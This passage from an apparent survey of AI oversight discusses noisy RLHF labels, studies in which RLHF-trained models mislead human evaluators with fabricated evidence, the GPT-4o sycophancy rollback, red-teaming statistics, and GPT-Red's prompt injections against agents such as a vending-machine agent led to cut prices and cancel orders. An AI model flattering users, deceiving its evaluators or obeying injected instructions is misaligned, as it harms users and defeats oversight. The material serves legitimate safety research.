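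With 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a failure, so some failures were mild. Still, these people agreed with themselves about as often as two different labellers agree in the other studies, so part of what looks like disagreement between people may be inconsistency within each person. The researchers responded by keeping only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 673.

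*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels record no preference. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed one on the spot from the wording. Wu's participants, who defended choices they had not made, fit this description.

In most labelling datasets, no one rates the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked for similar items that the same person had rated out of 100, and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. They used PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a request was. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 comparisons were inconsistent. In PRISM, the share was 20% in the main count but about 55% in a check that used a much larger pool of pairs.

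All 673 PluriHarms comparisons came from seven pairs of similar requests. In four of those pairs, the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful, so a difference of 15 points might be correct. The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the researchers judged the requests to be equivalent. On these, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a reworded version.

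Some people in PRISM rated an identical exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which those ratings were inconsistent. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases. Because they had picked the cases for their inconsistency, the examples show how far a rating can move, but not how often that happens.

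Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. They simulated panels of five, a realistic size for labelling work. Two things weaken this as evidence that labels are unreliable. First, in their breakdown, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent half did, so some requests were evidently so borderline that almost any change of panel could change the verdict. Second, they measured inconsistency differently here, by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy or self-harm, so someone who drew careful distinctions between requests on one theme could score as inconsistent.

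The direction of the differences is more worrying, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If the less consistent raters' scores are errors, they are systematic ones that lean towards permissiveness. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so screening raters by these traits would not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better model. They recommend repeating about 5% of items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

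### Random flips and flips with a pattern

An experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, compares the two kinds of error directly. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ( *β* [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the system being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that its starting version gives, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting version.

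Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a small model of 2.8 billion parameters on a public dataset of human preferences after flipping some of the labels. They flipped labels at random in one version and by answer length in the other, so that the data favoured shorter answers. They measured how often the trained model favoured the answer people had chosen in new pairs, where guessing would score 50%. They also tested Dr.DPO, a variant of the DPO training method designed to withstand wrong labels.

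| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 40% of labels at random removed about half of DPO's advantage over guessing, while flipping only 10% by length removed nearly all of that advantage. Flips by length do more damage because they all follow one simple rule, which the model can learn and apply to every new pair, whereas random flips contradict one another.

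The exact figures are uncertain. DPO scored higher with 20% of labels flipped by length than with 10%, so single entries may be off by a few points. The original labels were also noisy. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic tool for finding suspicious labels on five datasets, and it flagged 39% of the labels in this one. Cho and colleagues' length rule was also artificial, and a real bias would probably be less consistent. The difference between the two kinds of flip still seems much too large for these problems to explain.

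### What averaging and robust training can absorb

Defenders of RLHF can reply that it doesn't need each label to be reliable. Purely random errors shrink the differences in score but leave the answers in the right order, and extra labels recover the lost signal, following the 1/(1 − 2*e*)² rule. A reward model that pools thousands of choices may be more consistent than any of the people who made them.

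Developers can also change the training formula. Ordinary training pushes hardest on the pairs where the model most strongly disagrees with the label, and many mislabelled pairs are among them. Wang and colleagues derive a correction. With Δ for the difference in score between the chosen and the rejected answer, and *η* for the share of labels flipped, they minimise

−log[ (exp(Δ) + *a*) / (exp(Δ) + 1) ], where *a* = *η*/(1 − *η*)

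This is the ordinary formula when *a* is zero. With a larger *a*, training nearly ignores pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label, and concentrates on pairs whose two answers the model scores about equally. Developers rarely know *η*, so they have to guess it. Wang and colleagues prove that guessing too high does no harm in theory, as long as the guess stays below one half.

Dr.DPO, which uses a different correction, beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random flipping in the table. Cho and colleagues' own method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is most sensitive to small changes in the model. When they flipped 20% of labels at random, 30% of the least-weighted fifth of pairs had flipped labels. The method therefore picked out flipped labels better than chance, but most of the pairs in that fifth were correctly labelled.

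Random errors still make the trained model somewhat worse. Cho and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often its answers won against a reference model's. Flipping 20% of labels at random reduced the win rate from 32.1% to 25.1% with a standard method, and from 35.7% to 27.8% with their own. More data might recover some of the loss for both methods.

The defence stops working when errors depend on what the answers contain. The correction by Wang and colleagues assumes the same flip rate for every pair, but Pan and colleagues argue that real labellers make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous requests. An average error rate of 20% could mean that every pair has a 20% chance of a wrong label, or that people consistently get the same fifth of the pairs wrong. The right order still holds in the first case, but in the second, collecting more labels for the difficult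 fifth only reinforces the mistakes.

Pan and colleagues propose a method that sets aside examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples. This should help with isolated mistakes. But if most labellers share a bias, similar examples will all have the same wrong label, so the method will find no conflict. Robust training might even strengthen a shared bias, because when most labels favour flattery, the labels from the few careful labellers who mark it down look like noise. Something similar may have happened to Dr.DPO, which scored below both ordinary DPO and guessing once 20% of labels had been flipped by length.

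### Right answers and plausible ones

Time and skill matter most when a wrong answer looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people caught a model's mistakes before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would take around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

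Wen and colleagues used three sources of reward. For the questions, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preference labels from a public website. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. They did this because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on tests like these.

| Task and source of reward | Hit rate before RLHF | Hit rate after | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after |
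|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preference labels | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The hit rate here covers only the model's wrong answers, while the error rate covers all its answers. Even before RLHF, people judging the answers to questions did only slightly better than chance. After it, they did worse than chance in one of the two versions. People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

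The evaluators were as diligent after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the model's answers had changed. Before RLHF, it sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

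A follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. They inspected the code and found that the training setup had cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its length. They estimate that this made 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not reward answers for being true and mostly rewarded them for sounding convincing.

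Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training with general preference labels then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only this setting, one of three, and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Some of the difference also comes from using a newer model. When they gave it the shortened passages, its accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as its reward rose. They found milder versions of the same faults in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if those accounted for most of the effect there.

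Wen's team replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The original paper had not mentioned either choice.

The measurements of the human evaluators still stand, since people did miss more of the trained model's mistakes. The disagreement is about how often normal training produces such a model. Together, the two sets of results suggest that this depends on whether the source of the reward can check an answer against the facts. General preference labels helped make a model more truthful when the passage was available, which is good evidence for the defenders of RLHF. Labellers can often check the facts when they compare two short factual answers, but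 they may not be able to when they have ten minutes for an unfamiliar program.

### Approval from users

Labellers can also judge their own preferences correctly and still steer a model badly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had become too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

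The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT (Willison, 2025). In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Changes to the model's memory and data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

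A developer can tell paid labellers to mark down flattery, but users who click a feedback button follow no instructions and answer only for themselves. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference, and accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. The rollback is therefore weaker evidence against careful labelling than against treating approval as a measure of quality. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was informative on average. But optimisation can turn a small preference for agreement, shared by many users, into a habit in the model.

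OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its own tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured much the same approval that had helped cause it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But evidence of long-term satisfaction arrives long after the answer, so training on it brings back the latency problem that Shlegeris described.

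## Red teaming: finding faults before others do

The people who tried the GPT-4o update before its release used it normally and liked it. Red teamers would instead have tried to make it misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a Prussian army war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy.

### From brief to report

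Practice varies, but *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study based on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, describes four typical steps: a team guesses what might go wrong, plans its tests, carries them out and proposes fixes. The testers' brief usually lists the harms to look for, and often what they must not do. After the testers report their findings, the developer has to track each one, decide how serious it is, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without this follow-up "performative".

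In one case OpenAI described, testers from the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI answered some with engineering changes, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining the classifiers that monitor for misuse.

In an early exercise at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*) recruited 324 American crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. Each tester wrote a short plan and then talked to the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Afterwards, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks on models that are now very old.

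Red teaming can still find faults when testers are tired or unskilled. They find fewer, but a confirmed failure is useful however unreliable the tester who found it. A red team also depends more on its best members than on its average ones. If each of 50 testers independently has a 5% chance of thinking of a particular attack, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one of them will.

A developer who treats a clean red-teaming result as evidence of safety assumes that the testers thought of the failures that matter, had the skill to trigger them, and agreed that they were failures. Otherwise, the team could report no failures even if the model is unsafe.

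### What a clean result can prove

There is a simple statistical rule for tests that find nothing. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester draws *n* requests at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

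*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 random trials produce no failures, the rule of three lets us say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would still have 30,000 failures a day, and a persistent user who made 1,000 random attempts would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure.

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent random draw from the requests we care about. Red teamers choose their trials, so the rule doesn't apply to their results. For example, Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks in their data that involved writing code, although the models had trained partly on code. Suppose that 1% of real requests had been about code and that the models had mishandled all of them. If every one of the 38,961 attacks had failed, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below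 0.008%, when it was at least 1%.

Choosing trials can also distort the estimate in the other direction. Skilled attackers look where failures are likely, so their success rate should be higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. Finding no failures in their attempts is therefore more reassuring than finding none in the same number of random requests, but we can't use the formula to calculate how much more.

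Testers' trials are rarely independent either. About 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's exercise came from about 50 people. The crowdworkers earned more by finishing faster, and some reused one template with a word or two changed. A thousand near-copies of one attack provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers recognise only a fraction *h* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*hn*), so it doubles when they miss half.

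A developer could make the rule apply by sampling real conversations at random. The bound would then cover ordinary use but not attacks, because attackers also choose their requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an attack success rate is a meaningful measurement only if researchers define which attacks it covers and what counts as success. They accept that red teaming can also provide an "existence proof" that a system can fail, and that this doesn't require such definitions.

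Attack success rates also depend heavily on how successes are counted. In one published comparison, one method of attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers had picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request for the first method, but had judged only one reply for the second. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

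### What testers think to try

A few Anthropic staff tested the same models informally and found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data, which covered nearly 39,000 attempts by 324 people. Testers with similar backgrounds are likely to miss the same kinds of attack, and then the calculation for 50 independent testers no longer holds.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. One said there were too many possible prompts ever to cover them all. Nineteen worked only with single messages, which cannot reveal failures that develop over a longer conversation. The sample was mostly academic, so company red teams may be better at testing longer conversations.

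The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways their instructions differed. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

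To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers revised five real briefs for human testers, producing 45 versions that varied in which harms they named and how precisely. An AI attacker followed each version against five target models, making 22,500 attacks, and another AI judged the results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief included examples and 14.4% when it did not. They succeeded less often when the brief defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when it left harm undefined (18.7%). Naming a broad area of harm led to more successes (18.3%) than naming a narrower one (16.1%) or one specific harm (17.3%). Changing the area of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model under attack shifted them by a factor of 1.31, so the brief mattered almost as much as the model.

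The attackers in this experiment were AI systems, and people may respond differently to the same wording. The results on examples and definitions are less certain than the others because they compare only five original briefs, which differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". This would hold even if the experiment had found no effect of wording, because testers who look for only one kind of harm will rarely find another.

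### Deciding what counts as a failure

Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attacks again. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 between the reviewers and the original attacker on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. It was 0.55 among the reviewers alone. Judging whether an attack had succeeded was about as inconsistent as choosing between two summaries, since OpenAI's summary labellers agreed on 72% of pairs and would score about 0.44 on a similar scale.

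The main result of Anthropic's exercise also depended on the measure used. Larger models trained with RLHF were clearly harder to attack than smaller ones when judged by a reward model's scores, but no harder when judged by the testers' own ratings.

Researchers now usually leave this decision to software. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, while most of the rest relied on earlier work or on whatever their evaluation software treated as harmful. Wan's team then ran eight of the papers' automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's older Llama models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model.

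| Who or what judged the replies | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher using the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama-3 was the safer model, and one using OpenAI's moderation tool could have concluded the opposite. The classifier missed many successful requests for misinformation. The moderation tool flagged refusals, mostly of requests about weapons, apparently because the refusals mentioned bombs. Such reversals may be uncommon, since the two models scored within a point of each other on the other six evaluators, and only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

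All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, mostly that the attack had failed. The 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator counted as successes. One of the researchers did this annotation alone, and Wan and colleagues do not treat the labels as the truth. They note that someone who can tell whether a program would work may still accept an invented claim about a country they don't know.

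Rare failures make errors in judging more serious. If a fraction α of attacks really succeed, the measured success rate will on average be

hit rate × α + false alarm rate × (1 − α)

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognizes 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate will be about 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes will be false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues, who give the formula for this calculation, also work through a case in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

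### Pressure and strain

Testers also need their employer to want the faults found. People interviewed by Ren and colleagues said testing often began only after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding would delay the product. One tester said his boss hinted, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the "blue team" of defenders should win. Another said managers ordered his team to stop after it found a serious flaw in a weather-prediction system.

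Some teams had narrow briefs. A tester of a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. Testing like this can satisfy a regulator without covering any harm that isn't on the list. The teams were also often small and junior. One project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns.

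Many of the people interviewed found the work distressing, especially when it involved violent or pornographic images, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. In one company, managers gradually moved women into testing for pornography because they thought women were less likely to quit. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that some of the harm comes from the adversarial role itself, which testers have to adopt to do the job well, and that employers should treat the harm as a workplace safety issue.

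Seventeen interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly reported enjoying the task. They had clear warnings and could avoid topics that upset them, so good working conditions may prevent some of the strain. But the topics people avoid may get less testing.

### People and automated testers

Automated attackers don't get tired or upset, and they can make far more attempts than people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security puzzles run by the company Dreadnode, in which players had to get past a language model's safeguards. Players who used some automation on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight.

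Among successful attempts, people working by hand were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues warn that this is partly a selection effect, since few people would write a program to solve a puzzle that takes them two minutes by hand. They still suggest that human intuition can find creative shortcuts. Their breakdown by type of puzzle doesn't clearly support this, because people were faster on puzzles that called for systematic search, where intuition should matter least.

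The difference in success rates is also hard to interpret. The classification began by labelling sessions with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so people who tried a few times and gave up lowered the manual success rate. Players who can automate an attack may also be more skilled to begin with. The study is better evidence that persistence helps than that automation produces better attacks.

A later comparison, from July 2026, shows a much larger gap. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced a model that the company had trained to attack other models. It specialises in prompt injection, or planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for making other models fail, and rewarded those models for resisting while still completing their tasks. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a replica of a public competition, using scenarios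 that GPT-Red had not trained on. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

How much better this makes GPT-Red depends partly on how many tries each side had, which OpenAI did not state in its announcement. A tester with a 13% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 13 independent tries about 84% of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the original competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Of their 67,634 submissions, 8,648 (also about 13%) succeeded, but this is a rate per submission across all the models. The participants were volunteers in an open contest, so their average may be well below what a team of specialists could achieve.

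Other results suggest that the advantage is real. OpenAI's research paper, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5, a general model with no special training in attack, did about as well as the human testers even when it couldn't practise on the target, and much better when it could. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 at getting a coding agent to leak data. It also achieved all three of its goals against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The goals included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

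Human teams could not have produced as many attacks as training requires. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new to the model, but the attacker was the one it had trained against. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists attackers who work differently.

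### What human testers still add

People still decide what an automated attacker should look for and what counts as success. Feffer's results suggest that these decisions have a large effect even when AI systems do all the attacking and judging. Someone also has to check the automated judge's verdicts, which raises the problems of auditing an AI checker.

A red team can examine more than the model. Majumdar and colleagues want lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field to take part from the planning stage, and to ask whether a product needs AI or how its users might come to rely on it too much. OpenAI rewards its attacker for successful prompt injections, not for raising such questions.

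Expertise in the field isn't always enough, though. Ren and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers had consulted psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or irritating coming from a chatbot. Ordinary users would have been better at finding that fault.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers and help them develop their skills. This seems sensible if people will keep writing the briefs and judging unfamiliar harms. But the case for human testers rests mostly on interviews and professional experience. A count of the faults that people found and automated attackers missed would strengthen it.

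Testers with a much lower success rate can still be useful if they find different faults. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in OpenAI's comparison. Adding the human successes would leave that total unchanged if people succeeded only where GPT-Red also did, and would raise it to 97% if they succeeded only where it failed. If the human successes were unrelated to GPT-Red's, the total would be about 86%. OpenAI's announcement does not report the overlap, but the company says it will continue to use human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red.

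## Reviewing expert work with an AI critic's help

A reviewer decides whether something a model has produced, such as a program, a proof or a research report, is good enough to use. The reviewer needs enough skill to follow the work and enough time to read it, and models are producing longer work.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks this growth with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the originals, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

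The length of the time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But METR estimates a task's length from how long it took the people who tried it, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR measured a model's horizon at 27 hours, the true figure could be between about 12 and 62 hours.

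Even 12 hours is more than a working day, and a reviewer with one hour to check a 27-hour task would have less than 4% of the time a skilled person would need to do it. Reading work is usually quicker than doing it, but models fail half of the tasks at the limit of their horizon, so the reviewer can't assume that the work is sound. METR can score attempts at tasks that have checkable answers, but someone has to judge the work when a task has none.

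### How critique-assisted review works

Critique-assisted review gives most of the searching to a second AI model, the critic:

1. A model produces a piece of work.
2. The critic reads it and lists possible faults, usually next to the passage where each one occurs.
3. The reviewer checks each criticism and decides whether it is real.
4. The reviewer looks for faults that the critic missed, and then gives a verdict.

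The scheme assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault. This is often true of code. If the critic claims that an empty list will crash the program, the reviewer can try an empty list. It is less clearly true of a complaint that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, because checking the complaint may take as much expertise as noticing the problem.

The scheme also assumes that the reviewer keeps looking after the critic's list ends. Let *c* be the share of faults that the critic lists, *a* the chance that the reviewer accepts a true criticism, and *s* the chance that the reviewer finds a fault the critic did not list. The hit rate is then

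*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of all faults. An AI critic also lists half of them, and the reviewer accepts 90% of its true criticisms. If the reviewer still finds half of the faults the critic missed, the share caught rises to 70%. If the reviewer stops at the end of the list, it falls to 45%, which is worse than having no critic. Stopping early does less harm with a better critic, so if the critic lists 80% of the faults, the reviewer catches 72% without adding any.

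In practice *s* is probably lower than the reviewer's unaided hit rate, since the faults the critic misses are likely to be harder to find than average. False criticisms matter too, because a reviewer who accepts them will reject sound work.

### Two early experiments at OpenAI

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested AI-assisted review on summaries of long passages. The summaries came from a model, from a person writing honestly, or from a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers had to write as many criticisms as they could, with no time limit. Half worked alone, and the others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

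| Result | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries that drew any criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Reviewers with the critic found many more of the hidden flaws, though they still missed more than half. The share of accepted criticisms that were false stayed about the same, but the number of false ones rose because reviewers accepted more criticisms overall. Few reviewers reworked the critic's output, and they edited only 15% of the criticisms they adopted.

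Two years later, OpenAI tried the method on code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF.

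When the contractors compared two critiques of ordinary faulty code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more when the bug had been inserted and they had a description of it. Reviewers in real use have no such description, which is a reason for caution about step 3 of the scheme.

The human reviewers in this study reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese's team thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

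For a more natural test, the team used bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and that a contractor had already caught. Contractors compared critiques without knowing their source. Over critiques written by an unaided person, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time and those from a person working with CriticGPT 60% of the time.

The people in these teams often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom wrote new ones. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone, but they contained fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs, which were common in CriticGPT's own output. In terms of the formula, the reviewers seem to have contributed mostly through *a* and very little through *s*.

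McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of that difference arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded right.

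The critic's clearest failure was in competition programming. Contractors had 20 minutes to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one without running either, and the critic gave no significant help. The problems were so hard that McAleese's team had to generate many solutions to find any that passed. The team suspected that a single critique, produced with far less computation than the solutions, was too weak to catch the resulting bugs.

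All of this code was short, with answers in the training data averaging 300 to 400 tokens. At 50 minutes per 400 tokens, a 10,000-token program would take about 21 hours to review. Some of the 50 minutes went into understanding the task and writing comments, so review time would not grow quite in proportion to length. But longer programs also have faults that spread across many lines or several files, which the study did not cover. Today's critics are much stronger than CriticGPT, but the people who check their lists have no more time than they had in 2024.

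### When the reviewer defers to the model

Some of the most encouraging early evidence came from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People who answered hard questions while talking to an AI model scored higher than either people or the model alone, and questioning the model seemed to have helped them catch its mistakes.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. If someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of the rest, this strategy scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. If the model alone gets 70% on every kind of question, the pair beats it even though the person found no errors by examining the model's reasoning.

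The gain comes from what the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models improve. Once the model gets right everything the person knows, this strategy scores the same as the model alone.

The transcripts from the factual exam questions fit this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. People may simply have talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. The other half of the experiment used long stories that people had no time to read in full. Prior knowledge could not help there, and conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy.

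Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. A second group, who also read the model's arguments for both answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

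The main experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each one, participants:

1. said how likely they thought each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always;
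3. revised their estimate;
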